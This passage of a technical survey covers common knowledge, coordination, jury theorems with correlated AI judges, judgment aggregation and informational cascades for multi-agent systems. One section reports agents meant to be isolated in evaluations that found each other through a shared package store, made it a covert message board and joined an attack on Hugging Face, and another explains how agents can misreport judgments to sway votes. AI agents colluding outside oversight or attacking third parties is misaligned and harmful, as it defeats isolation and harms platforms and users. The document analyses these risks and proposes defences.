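where $a$ is the prescribing agent. It says that after the announcement of the danger, $a$ still doesn't know about the lithium. Whether this holds depends on what $a$ knew before, so the same message may be permissible to one agent and not to another.

Silence can also reveal a secret. If the psychiatric agent always warns about danger and says nothing this time, the prescribing agent can conclude that the patient doesn't take lithium. A separate checker that only approves or blocks each prescription would keep the records from the other agents, but a block reveals the same information as the warning did. When no permitted message can both prevent the harm and keep the secret, the psychiatric agent can ask the patient whether it may tell the prescriber. The secret is hers, and she may well choose to share it to avoid being poisoned.

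## Getting common knowledge for joint action

Once the hospital agents have pooled their information, any one of them can cancel the dangerous prescription. That agent has to know about the danger, but the others don't need to know that it knows. Some tasks require agents to know more about each other. Suppose the patient is to switch blood thinners, and one agent has to stop the old drug just as a second agent starts the new one. If only the first agent acts, her blood may clot. If only the second acts, she gets both drugs and may bleed. If neither acts, she stays on the old drug for another day, which does little harm. Each agent should therefore act only if it can count on the other to act, which in turn depends on whether the other can count on it.

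*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) notes that perfect coordination requires common knowledge. Both agents must know the plan, both must know that they both know it, and so on without end.

### Two generals and a messenger

The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978. Two generals camp on separate hills above a valley where the enemy waits. They win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or captured on the way. On this night, the messenger always gets through.

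General A sends the message "attack at dawn". When it arrives, B knows the plan. But A won't attack until A knows that B knows it, so B sends a confirmation. When the confirmation arrives, A knows that B knows the plan. But B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and if it didn't, A will stay in camp. A can confirm the confirmation, but then A doesn't know whether that message arrived. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge and leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived.

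Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. Assume that some procedure works, and consider the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. This number is at least one, because generals who have heard nothing have no plan to attack. Whoever sent the last delivered message can't tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. Since the generals only attack together, the other one must also attack, even if that message never arrives. The generals therefore attack after one message fewer, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

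A second argument shows that the generals need common knowledge to attack together. Suppose that both attack in some world. A's decision depends only on what A has observed, so A also attacks in every other world that A can't rule out. Because the procedure is correct, B attacks in all of those worlds too, so A knows that both are attacking. The same is true of B. Every path from a world with a joint attack therefore leads only to worlds with a joint attack. This is the condition for common knowledge, which messages that may get lost can't produce.

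Even if the generals don't have to attack at the same time, no procedure that relies on an unreliable messenger can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. A procedure can at best make this very likely.

### When every message arrives

Reliable delivery doesn't guarantee common knowledge either. In another example from Halpern and Moses, each message arrives either at once or exactly one second later, and has no timestamp. One second after sending a message, the sender knows that the recipient knows its content. But the recipient can't rule out that the message was only just sent, and so has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that the sender knows this. The sender has to allow for that wait too. Each further round of "the sender knows that the recipient knows" takes another second, so the two never reach common knowledge.

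Uncertainty about how long a message takes to arrive prevents its content from becoming common knowledge. If every message took exactly one second, its content would be common knowledge one second after it was sent. When the delay varies, a clock that both sender and receiver can read solves the problem. Suppose it is common knowledge that messages take at most one second. If a message is timestamped noon, then at one second past noon both know that it has arrived, both know that both know this, and so on.

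Few real systems have perfect clocks, but most tasks don't need perfect simultaneity. Halpern and Moses define weaker kinds of common knowledge and match each to what a group can do with it:

| What the agents can rely on | What they can have | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive within a known limit and give the time on a clock that everyone shares | Common knowledge | Act at the same instant |
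| Messages arrive within a known limit, and the agents' own clocks nearly agree | Timestamped common knowledge | Act when their own clocks show the agreed time |
| Everyone receives a message within a second of everyone else | Common knowledge within an interval | Act within a second of each other |
| Messages arrive sooner or later | Eventual common knowledge | All act in the end, with no deadline |

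A public announcement on a reliable channel belongs in the first row if everyone receives it at the same known moment, and in the third if the times of receipt differ slightly. For the blood thinners, the second row is the most useful. At noon one agent writes, "Change the drugs at 2 pm; this message will reach you by 1 pm." At 2 pm on its own clock, each agent knows the plan, knows that the other knows it at 2 pm on the other's clock, and so on. If the clocks differ by a few seconds, the patient is without a drug for a few seconds. Eventual common knowledge would be useless here, because one agent might act on Monday and the other on Thursday. Eventual common knowledge is enough for a new rule for formatting records, as long as old and new formats can coexist for a while.

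Taken strictly, these results imply that people never gain common knowledge either, since the father's words reach each muddy child at a slightly different time. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) extends the point to a handshake and concludes that the definition is at fault. It replaces the requirement that everyone know at the same time with one that each know when a particular event happens. The first general knows when sending the message that the second general, on receiving it, knows that the first knew its content when sending it, and so on. This requires only that in every possible history either both events happen or neither does.

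In their version of the attack, the generals plan to strike at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who always arrives but may take between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Under the old definition, they don't gain common knowledge before sundown, which leaves no time to prepare. But it is obviously safe for the first general to start preparing when the emissary leaves and for the second to start when the emissary arrives, and the new definition explains why. It helps only when the uncertainty is about the delay. If the emissary might never arrive, the first event can happen without the second, and the original problem returns.

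A designer can sometimes avoid the need for common knowledge by giving both halves of the task to one agent. If a single entry in the pharmacy system replaces the old drug with the new one, the agents don't have to coordinate.

### The electronic mail game

The generals want certainty. Agents that weigh risks might be expected to act once enough confirmations had gone back and forth, but Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, shows that they may not. Two players, Lizzi and Joanna in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein’s Proof*, each choose A or B. The right choice depends on the state of the world, which is state 1 with probability 51% and state 2 with probability 49%. These payoffs have the structure of Rubinstein's game:

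| Choices | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 2 each | 0 each |
| Both choose B | 0 each | 2 each |
| One of each | A gets 0, B loses 4 | A gets 0, B loses 4 |

A is the safe choice, and B brings a gain only if the state is 2 and both players choose it. Only Lizzi learns the state. In state 2, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's, Joanna's computer sends back a confirmation, Lizzi's confirms that confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. Each player sees how many messages her own computer sent.

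In state 1, Lizzi can't gain by choosing B, so assume she chooses A. If Joanna receives nothing, the state is almost certainly 1, and she chooses A too. Suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost (probability 1%), or it arrived and the reply got lost (probability 0.99%). Given that no reply came, the first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case Joanna chooses A. Even if Joanna chooses B in the other case, B gives Lizzi an average of $0.4975 \times 2 - 0.5025 \times 4$, or about $-1$, so Lizzi chooses A.

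Joanna reasons the same way when her first confirmation goes unanswered, and so does Lizzi at the next step. However many messages arrive, the player whose latest message got no reply thinks it more likely than not that the other player is one step behind and will therefore choose A. So both choose A even after a hundred confirmations, although they have both long known that B would be better for both of them.

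The confirmations cause the problem. Suppose Lizzi's computer sends one message and Joanna's doesn't reply. In state 2, Lizzi knows that Joanna has a 99% chance of having received it. If Joanna chooses B whenever she gets the message, B gives Lizzi an average of $0.99 \times 2 - 0.01 \times 4 = 1.94$, so she chooses it, and Joanna does best to choose it too. They now succeed in 99% of cases. An engineer who adds confirmations to make a group of agents more reliable can therefore stop them from acting together at all, if the agents react to each one.

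### How sure is sure enough

The version with one message works because the players have a good approximation of common knowledge, which *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) calls common $p$-belief. A statement is common $p$-belief when everyone gives it a probability of at least $p$, everyone gives a probability of at least $p$ to everyone doing so, and so on without end. When the statement "Lizzi's message arrived" is true, Joanna is certain of it and Lizzi gives it a probability of 99%. Because both give it at least 99% whenever it is true, each also gives at least 99% to both of them doing so. The same reasoning applies at every higher level, so the statement is common 99%-belief whenever it is true.

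How high $p$ has to be depends on the stakes. Let $g$ be what each agent gains if both act and $\ell$ what it loses by acting alone, with waiting worth zero. Acting pays if

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,\ell \ge 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p \ge \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}$$

In the electronic mail game, the threshold is $4/(2+4)$, or two-thirds. With a single message, $p$ is 99%, well above the threshold. With automatic confirmations, the player waiting for a reply always thinks thechance that the latest message arrived is less than 50%, so $p$ cannot reach the threshold.

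For the blood thinners, suppose that a successful change today is worth 1 and that acting alone costs 999, because a clot or a bleed could kill the patient. The threshold is then 99.9%:

| Copies of the order sent | Chance that at least one arrives | Should the sender act? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | no |
| 2 | 99.99% | yes |
| 3 | 99.9999% | yes |

This assumes that copies get lost independently. If they are usually lost because a network failure stops all of them, extra copies add little, and the agents should wait. Even with common p-belief, each agent does best to wait if it expects the other to wait, so the designer has to give them the rule as well as the message.

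### Choosing the same word

Language-model agents may not make good use of what they know about each other, a difficulty that these proofs don't address. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) tests this with Schelling points, which are options that people choose without communicating because they expect others to find them obvious too. Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same four words, and win if they pick the same word. In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

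The best choice depends on who knows what. If both know each other's profession, "stitches" suits both. If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor, the surgeon can be expected to choose "scalpel", and the tailor should follow. If neither knows, Rocca and colleagues expect "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either job. They ran ten scenarios with three kinds of prompt on 14 models:

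| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | How often most models agreed on it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | less than half the time |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | about 20–30% |
| Neither | bicycle | 10–30% with a prompt to consider the other player's knowledge, almost never without it |

Gemini 3.1 Pro got nearly everything right in the first two conditions but had trouble with the third unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. When only the tailor knew, the usual mistake was that the tailor ignored the surgeon's ignorance. When neither knew, at least one player usually chose the word for its own job. Some models correctly described what each player knew but still chose the wrong word.

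The test used only ten scenarios, and most of the models were small. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have made the intended words easier for it to find. The third condition is debatable too, because a surgeon who sees "fabric" and "stitches" on the list could guess that the other player is a tailor and sensibly choose "stitches". But overlooking what a partner doesn't know is a danger in the hospital, where an agent may act on a plan that it has never passed on. A designer can reduce this danger by telling each agent what the others have and have not received.

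Song and colleagues propose a key-and-door test in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). The agents would have to work out the colour of the key and then unlock the door at the same moment. The group would count as having approximate common knowledge of a fact when the agents agree about the fact and about each other's beliefs, acknowledge this to each other ("I know that you know"), and don't change their minds for at least three turns. Song and colleagues expect the agents to do best when the prompt asks them to state what the others believe, but they report no results.

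The generals could pass most of this test after a few successful messages, since it checks only two levels of belief. A language model may also write "I know that you know" without relying on that claim when it acts. A more informative test would penalize unlocking the door alone and check whether the agents still try to unlock it.

### Agents that had not been told of each other

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that share a place to write but don't know it. In each run, four agents got short arithmetic tasks, two of which were halves of one problem. One agent had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and another the digits of 861298, which gives 34. Both had to report the product, 1326, but neither had the other's number. All four could save notes in a store that their instructions described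 as a convenience for their own work, and nothing mentioned other agents. The instructions did include the advice "check your workspace again before submitting".

A second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently from a written description. With GPT-6 Astra, both agents got the right answer in this many of 50 runs:

| Store | Advice to check again | Original | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|---|
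| Shared | yes | 49 | 47 |
| Shared | no | 1 | 0 |
| Separate for each agent | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Shared, with both halves already in it | yes | 50 | 50 |

The agents checked the store at the start, when it was empty. The advice made them check again after the other agent had written something. Other models failed at an earlier step. In 100 original runs of the main experiment, Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved its half of the problem, so there was nothing to find, but it used the other half every time the researchers put it in the store. The differences between models didn't match how advanced they were.

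These results don't show that the agents meant to help each other. GPT-6 Astra saved its half just as often when the store was private, which suggests that it was keeping notes for itself. In the original runs, 381 agents had half of the problem and read another agent's entry. Only 21 of them mentioned another party in their recorded reasoning, and 20 of those did so before they had seen another agent's entry. The task also made the notes easy to find, because its text named both halves and agents tended to use those names for their notes. With different wording and a lower reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs.

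In epistemic logic terms, these agents pooled their knowledge without learning anything about each other. An agent that read "39" learned the missing number, but not that another agent existed. This was enough because each agent could submit its answer at any time and lost nothing if the other failed. The same agents could not have changed the blood thinners safely, because neither had any reason to expect the other to do its part.

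### What a shared log makes common knowledge

All the levels of group knowledge, including common knowledge, coincide when agents know exactly what is in one shared memory. A log that every agent can read doesn't guarantee this, because some agents may not have read the latest entries. If one agent enters the drug change at 10:00 and the other last read the log at 9:55, only the first knows about it. Agents that read the same log also lack common knowledge of its contents if they don't know that the others read it, as in the arithmetic experiment.

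Read receipts don't give the agents common knowledge, for the same reason that messengers don't give it to the generals. If the second agent's receipt appears in the log, the first agent still has to read it, and the second has to know that the first has read it.

A fixed schedule works better. Suppose every agent knows that orders entered by noon take effect at 2 pm, and that every agent reads all new entries between noon and 2 pm. An order entered at 10 am is then timestamped common knowledge at 2 pm. If an agent might crash and miss its reading, the agents have at most common p-belief, and the designer has to compare the chance of a crash with the threshold. The rule also fails if an agent sees only a summary or the latest part of a long log.

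At best, the log gives the agents common knowledge only of its contents, not of whether they are true. The patient can't read the log and so doesn't share this common knowledge.

### Coordination against the people the agents serve

Everything that helps agents change two drugs together also helps them do things that nobody wants. An incident in July 2026 prompted the study by Abrahamsson and colleagues. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other in OpenAI evaluations noticed each other's traces in a shared store of software packages and turned part of it into a message board. The independent evaluator METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

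The electronic mail game suggests that an unreliable channel may protect people from a harmful plan if the plan fails unless several agents act together and an agent that acts alone gets caught. Each agent may then keep waiting for the others. This defence works only against plans of that kind. It wouldn't have stopped the agents in the arithmetic experiment, because they didn't need assurance about what the others would do.

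Separate stores did stop them, and Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separate stores wherever agents don't need to share. Where agents do share a store, the system should record who wrote each entry so that the designer can monitor when one agent reads another's entries. Not every such read is an exchange, however. In 61 of 76 apparent exchanges in one set of runs with GPT-5 nano, an agent was looking up a note of its own that another agent had overwritten.

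## Combining votes and judgments into one answer

Agents that have the same facts can still disagree about what follows from them. Suppose nine agents read a patient's complete records and each says whether the discharge plan is safe. Some of them will be wrong, and the group needs one answer. The obvious method is a majority vote, and the best argument for it is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

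The Condorcet jury theorem is about a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists its assumptions. All voters are equally competent, each is right more often than wrong, everyone votes, and no vote depends on another vote or on a shared influence. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority of an odd-sized group is right increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each of $N$ voters is right with probability $p$, this chance is

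$$\sum_{k>N/2}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time in a group of nine and 98% of the time in a group of 25. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of nine is right 27% of the time, and larger groups do worse. So a vote can't replace pooling information in tasks like those in HiddenBench, where the shared facts make each agent more likely to be wrong than right.

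### Agents that make the same mistakes

Language models learn from overlapping data and often fail on the same cases, so their votes are not independent. The usual measure of this is the correlation $r$ between two agents' errors. It is 0 if one agent's errors tell us nothing about the other's, and 1 if the two always go wrong together. When every pair of agents has the same correlation, the average of $N$ votes is only as stable as the average of a smaller number of independent votes:

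$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

However many agents the designer adds, this effective group size never exceeds $1/r$.

Karge describes a simple way in which such correlation can arise. Each agent adopts the verdict of a shared source with probability $\pi$ and otherwise judges for itself. If the source is exactly as accurate as the agents, then $r = \pi^2$. The source could be a report they have all read or a misconception in their training data. The table below shows how often a majority is right when each agent is right 70% of the time, first with independent votes and then with $\pi = 62.5\%$, which gives a correlation of 0.39:

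| Voters | Independent | Sharing a source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 73% |
| 9 | 90% | 72% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 70% |

When the source is wrong, each agent has only a 26% chance of being right, so the majority in a large group is almost always wrong too. A very large group is therefore no better than one agent. The theorem Karge uses guarantees success for large groups of such agents only if each follows the source less than 29% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08.

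In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 in a real panel. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The panel's effective group size was 2.18. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. On two other sets of sentences, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges, even when they used the right answers.

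Unanimous answers were also less reliable than they seemed. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. All nine were right on 29% of pairs, whereas independent judges of the same quality would all be right on about 3%. Some pairs are easier than others, which would produce some of this agreement, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

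People disagreed a lot on a third of the pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effective group size was also about two on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. The models are older than today's best, and newer models' errors may be more or less correlated.

### How many approvals to require

A majority is only one possible threshold. Suppose five independent agents review discharge plans. Each approves 80% of the safe plans and 25% of the dangerous ones. The designer can require any number of approvals:

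| Approvals required | Safe plans that pass | Dangerous plans that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 76.3% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 36.7% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.1% |

If safe and dangerous plans are equally common, and passing a dangerous plan is as bad as blocking a safe one, it is best to require three approvals. If passing a dangerous plan is ten times as bad, the best number is four, and if it is 100 times as bad, the best number is five.

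Correlated errors weaken this protection. If each agent follows a shared source half the time, and the source also approves 25% of dangerous plans, the five agents unanimously approve 2.4% of dangerous plans, 24 times as many as before.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They estimated the correlation between the underlying scores that lead models to approve or reject. (This is usually higher than the correlation between the votes, so it doesn't belong in the formula for $N_{\text{eff}}$.) Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, so asking the same model three times and taking the majority achieved almost nothing. Openly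 available models from different families had an average of about 0.6. With a correlation $\rho$ of this kind, the error rate of a majority vote never falls below

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents that are right 80% of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, this limit is about 14%, against 20% for a single agent.

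Li and Hai then used half of the cases to choose thresholds for committees of three to nine agents, and tested them on the other half. They measured the average loss, weighting the two kinds of mistake by how much they matter. The loss was 60.25 with a simple majority. It fell to 52.50 when they used the weights to choose thresholds but treated the agents as independent, and to 50.77 when they also modelled the correlations. So most of the improvement came from taking the weights into account. But in these tests, neither kind of mistake had more than four times the weight of the other. Correlations may matter more in a hospital, where a designer is likely to rely on near-unanimity.

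The correlation between agents' votes can also differ between safe and dangerous plans. If agents are more likely to all approve a dangerous plan than to all approve a safe one, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of safety than a divided vote.

### What the patient sees

Someone who consults several agents sees their individual answers as well as the majority's answer. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often independent advisers visibly split, with at least two on each side. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but the advisers still split on 61% of questions. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a visible split becomes more likely than a correct majority once there are enough advisers. At 70%, this happens with 14 advisers.

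This is a mathematical model, and experiments would have to show how people react to such splits. A patient might reasonably trust a narrow majority less. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 84% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. But a patient who takes every split as a sign of failure will ignore a lot of good advice. Unless the questions are easy, the designer should worry more about a panel that hardly ever splits, because it probably contains several copies of one opinion.

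### Agents that may abstain

The classical theorem requires everyone to vote, which can make the group less accurate when some agents are bad at the task. Suppose five of nine agents are right 80% of the time and the other four are right 40% of the time. If all nine vote independently, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single good agent. If the four weak agents abstain, the majority is right 94% of the time.

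Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a jury theorem for agents that learn when to abstain. Each agent first works through practice cases and finds out after each one whether it was right. It then uses its record to calculate the probability that it is right more than half the time on such cases, and it votes on the final case only if this probability is above a set threshold. For example, an agent that started with no opinion of its own ability and got three cases right and two wrong would calculate a probability of 66%. It would vote if the threshold were 50% and abstain if it were 75%.

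Let $v_i$ be the chance that agent $i$ votes, $p_i$ its accuracy and $T-1$ the number of practice cases. The majority is right with probability at least

$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{\left(\sum_i (2p_i-1)\,v_i\right)^2}{2\sum_i\left((T-1)(2p_i-1)^2+4\right)}\right)$$

This guarantee is very weak for small groups. For the nine agents above, after 20 practice cases that sort them perfectly, the guaranteed chance of a correct majority is only 6%, while the true chance is 94%. With 900 agents in the same proportions, the guaranteed chance is more than 99%.

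The theorem assumes that there are two possible answers, that each agent's accuracy is fixed, that the final case is of the same kind as the practice cases, and that the agents' private judgments are independent. The guarantee approaches certainty as the group grows only if the average accuracy also stays clearly above one half and competent agents keep a reasonable chance of voting. Independence is again the hardest condition to meet, because agents that share a misconception may all have good records and all vote.

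The agents also decide whether to abstain based on their general record rather than their judgment of the particular case. An agent that is usually right about drug safety will vote on a patient with a rare metabolic disorder, even though its record is little evidence of how well it judges such patients. A designer who wants agents to recognise unusual cases needs a different test.

### When the questions depend on each other

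A group often has to answer several questions at once, and the answers must be consistent. Suppose three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. She is liable if and only if there was a contract and she broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did she break it? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
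| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the discursive dilemma, also known as the doctrinal paradox, each judge is consistent but the majority's answers contradict each other. *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (Porello, 2017) gives an example from the US Supreme Court. In *Arizona v. Fulminante*, the trial had to be revised if the defendant's confession was coerced and had affected the outcome. The votes of three of the nine Justices followed this pattern. Similarly, among three hospital agents, a majority might hold that the patient takes drug X, and a majority that her kidneys are failing, while only one agent holds both and concludes that she is in danger.

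A designer can tell in advance which sets of questions are at risk. Grandi (2018) proves in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* that majority voting is safe exactly when the rules connecting the questions can be written as a list of conditions that each involve at most two answers. "She does not take both X and Y" is such a condition. Suppose an odd number of agents vote, and a majority says she takes X and a majority says she takes Y. Any two majorities share at least one member, so some agent must have broken the rule by saying both. "If she takes X and her kidneys are failing, she is in danger" involves three answers. Three majorities may have no member in common, so the majority answers can break this rule even when no agent does.

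Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. As Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, state the result, no procedure for questions connected in such ways can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of complete and consistent individual judgments.
- It answers every question, and its answers are consistent.
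- It treats all voters alike (anonymity).
- Its result for each statement depends only on who accepts that statement, in the same way for every statement (systematicity).

The case of the three judges shows why. If the procedure treats all voters alike and all statements alike, whether the court accepts a statement can depend only on how many judges accept it. Suppose two acceptances are enough. Then the court accepts that there was a contract and that she broke it, so to be consistent it must find her liable. But two judges accept "she is not liable", so the court must accept that too. Now suppose two are not enough. Then the court doesn't accept that there was a contract, so it must accept "there was no contract", which only one judge accepts. One acceptance must therefore be enough. Since one judge accepts "she is liable", the court must find her liable even though it has accepted that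 there was no contract.

### Three procedures and how to manipulate them

Every workable procedure violates at least one of these conditions. In the premise-based procedure, the group takes a majority vote on each premise and deduces the conclusion, so it treats the conclusion differently from the other statements. The group then finds the defendant liable. In the conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on the conclusion and leaves the premises undecided, so it finds her not liable but gives no reasons.

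The choice affects accuracy as well as fairness. Suppose nine agents judge both premises about the patient, and each is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently. This is how often the group is right about whether she is in danger:

| The truth | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the drug and her kidneys are failing | 81% | 48% |
| Only one of these is true | 91% | 98% |
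| Neither is true | 99% | 99.9% |

An agent recognises the danger only if it gets both premises right, which happens 49% of the time. When agents vote on the conclusion, adding more of them therefore makes the group slightly worse at detecting real danger. The premise-based procedure detects far more real dangers but also gives more false alarms, which is usually worth accepting when a drug may kill. It also produces reasons that a doctor can check. The conclusion-based procedure is better when the agents may have good reasons outside the listed premises, such as an allergy that nobody thought to include. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) notes that legal scholars have long argued about when courts should use each procedure.

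A distance-based procedure chooses the consistent set of answers that requires changing the fewest of the voters' answers, so nobody has to sort the questions into premises and conclusions. In the court case, "yes, yes, yes", "yes, no, no" and "no, yes, no" each require changing four of the nine answers, so the court needs a tie-breaking rule. Ties are less common with more voters. This procedure suits a small set of connected questions with no natural order. Endriss and colleagues prove that its result can be extremely hard to compute for larger sets, while the premise-based result is easy to compute.

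An agent that cares about the verdict may be able to change it by misreporting its judgments. Under the premise-based procedure, if judge 2 wants the defendant found not liable, she can say that there was no contract. The majority then rejects that premise, and the defendant is not liable. Under the distance-based procedure, suppose the court breaks ties in favour of liability. Judge 3 can then get the defendant found not liable by copying judge 2's answers, because "yes, no, no" then requires only two changes. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a judge can do no better than vote for the verdict she wants. But whoever runs the court can decide the case by choosing whether the judges vote on the verdict or on the premises.

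Endriss and colleagues prove that determining whether an agent can manipulate the premise-based procedure is NP-complete, so it may take impractically long when there are many connected questions. They warn against relying on this difficulty to prevent manipulation. With only two premises, as in the hospital example, any agent can immediately see which false answer would help it get the outcome it wants.

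Porello instead keeps majority voting and changes the logic. In Porello's system, the group can infer that two statements are jointly true only if a single majority accepts both. It isn't enough for one majority to accept the first and another to accept the second. The answers "yes, yes, no" are then consistent. But a group that reasons this way may accept that the patient takes the drug and that her kidneys are failing, and still not raise the alarm.

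### When agents answer one after another

Votes also stop being independent when agents hear each other's answers before giving their own. Baltag, Christoff and colleagues (2013), in *Logical Models of Informational Cascades*, study this with a standard example. A white urn contains two white balls and one black, and a black urn contains two black balls and one white. Someone picks an urn at random and puts it in a room. The agents go in one at a time. Each draws a ball, looks at it in private, puts it back and writes a guess about which urn it is on a board that everyone can read. Each agent gets a reward if its own guess is right.

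Suppose the urn is the black one. The first agent guesses the colour of the ball it drew, so the others can infer what it saw. If the second agent draws the same colour, it makes the same guess. If it draws the other colour, the evidence is balanced, and the rule is that it goes by its own ball. Everyone can therefore infer the second ball too. What happens next depends on these two balls:

| First two balls | Probability | What happens next |
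|---|---|---|
| Both black | 4/9 | Everyone guesses black, correctly |
| Both white | 1/9 | Everyone guesses white, wrongly |
| One of each | 4/9 | The evidence cancels out and the process starts again |

If both balls were white, the odds in favour of the white urn are 4 to 1. If a third agent draws a black ball, the odds fall to 2 to 1, so it should still guess white. It would have guessed white whatever it drew, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its guess and is in the same position, as is every agent after it. This is called an informational cascade. A wrong cascade is a quarter as likely to start as a right one, so the group ends in a wrong cascade with probability 1/5, however many agents follow. If nine such agents voted by secret ballot instead, the majority would be right 86% of the time, and with 101 agents it would almost always be right.

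Baltag and colleagues prove that the agents in this example can't avoid a cascade even if they know about cascades. The agents are perfect reasoners with unlimited knowledge of each other's reasoning and of the procedure. After two guesses of "white", the third agent thinks the white urn more likely in every possible world of the model, whichever ball it has drawn, so announcing this deletes no worlds. The agents even have common knowledge that a cascade has begun, but this doesn't help them, because nobody has any further information about the earlier draws. The same happens if the agents count the evidence for each urn instead of calculating probabilities.

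A cascade rests on very little evidence, however long it lasts. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), agents in a cascade are close to indifferent between the options, so a little new information can end it. If one agent publicly shows a black ball after the first two white ones, the next agent to draw a black ball will have balanced evidence and guess black, even if a thousand agents have already guessed white. People don't fully understand this. In the experiment in *Fragility of information cascades*, participants went against a run of five or more identical guesses only 15% of the time. They also believed longer runs more strongly, although in theory the later guesses added no evidence.

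Language-model agents influence each other too. Weng and colleagues found in 2025 that debate makes them conform, as Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) report in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 small open models in teams of up to 30 copies. A single agent was right on 34% of school mathematics problems. At least one agent in a team of 30 was right on 54% of them, but voting raised accuracy very little. When agents could read each other's answers and revise their own twice, accuracy in teams of five rose to 62%.

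But the improvement was 26.5 points with one other agent and 26.6 points with 29 others. If it had come mainly from combining what the agents knew, adding agents should have increased it. Part of it probably came from extra thinking, because in the first round the agents had to answer before explaining anything. A single agent that could write five times as much gained 12 points on its own. These averages don't show how often an agent gave up a right answer to match the others.

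### Answering before discussing

The simplest protection against cascades is to collect every agent's answer in private before any agent speaks. In the hospital, each agent would record its answers about the drug and the kidneys, along with its conclusion and evidence. The software would then show all the records to every agent at once, and the agents would vote again in private. With nine agents, this takes 18 answers instead of nine, and nobody can act until the slowest agent has finished. The first answers will often be wrong if the agents started with different facts, so the group should decide by the second vote. But the first answers show whether an agent later changed its mind because of new evidence or only because it was outnumbered.

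Revealing evidence stops the cascade in the urn example because each agent has only one ball to report. Baltag and colleagues point out that a cascade can still form when agents have too much evidence to share all of it. A designer can then have a few agents ignore the others and use only their own evidence. This gives the group the independent evidence it needs, but makes those agents less accurate. After two guesses of the same colour, an agent that follows them is right 80% of the time, while one that relies only on its own ball is right 67% of the time.

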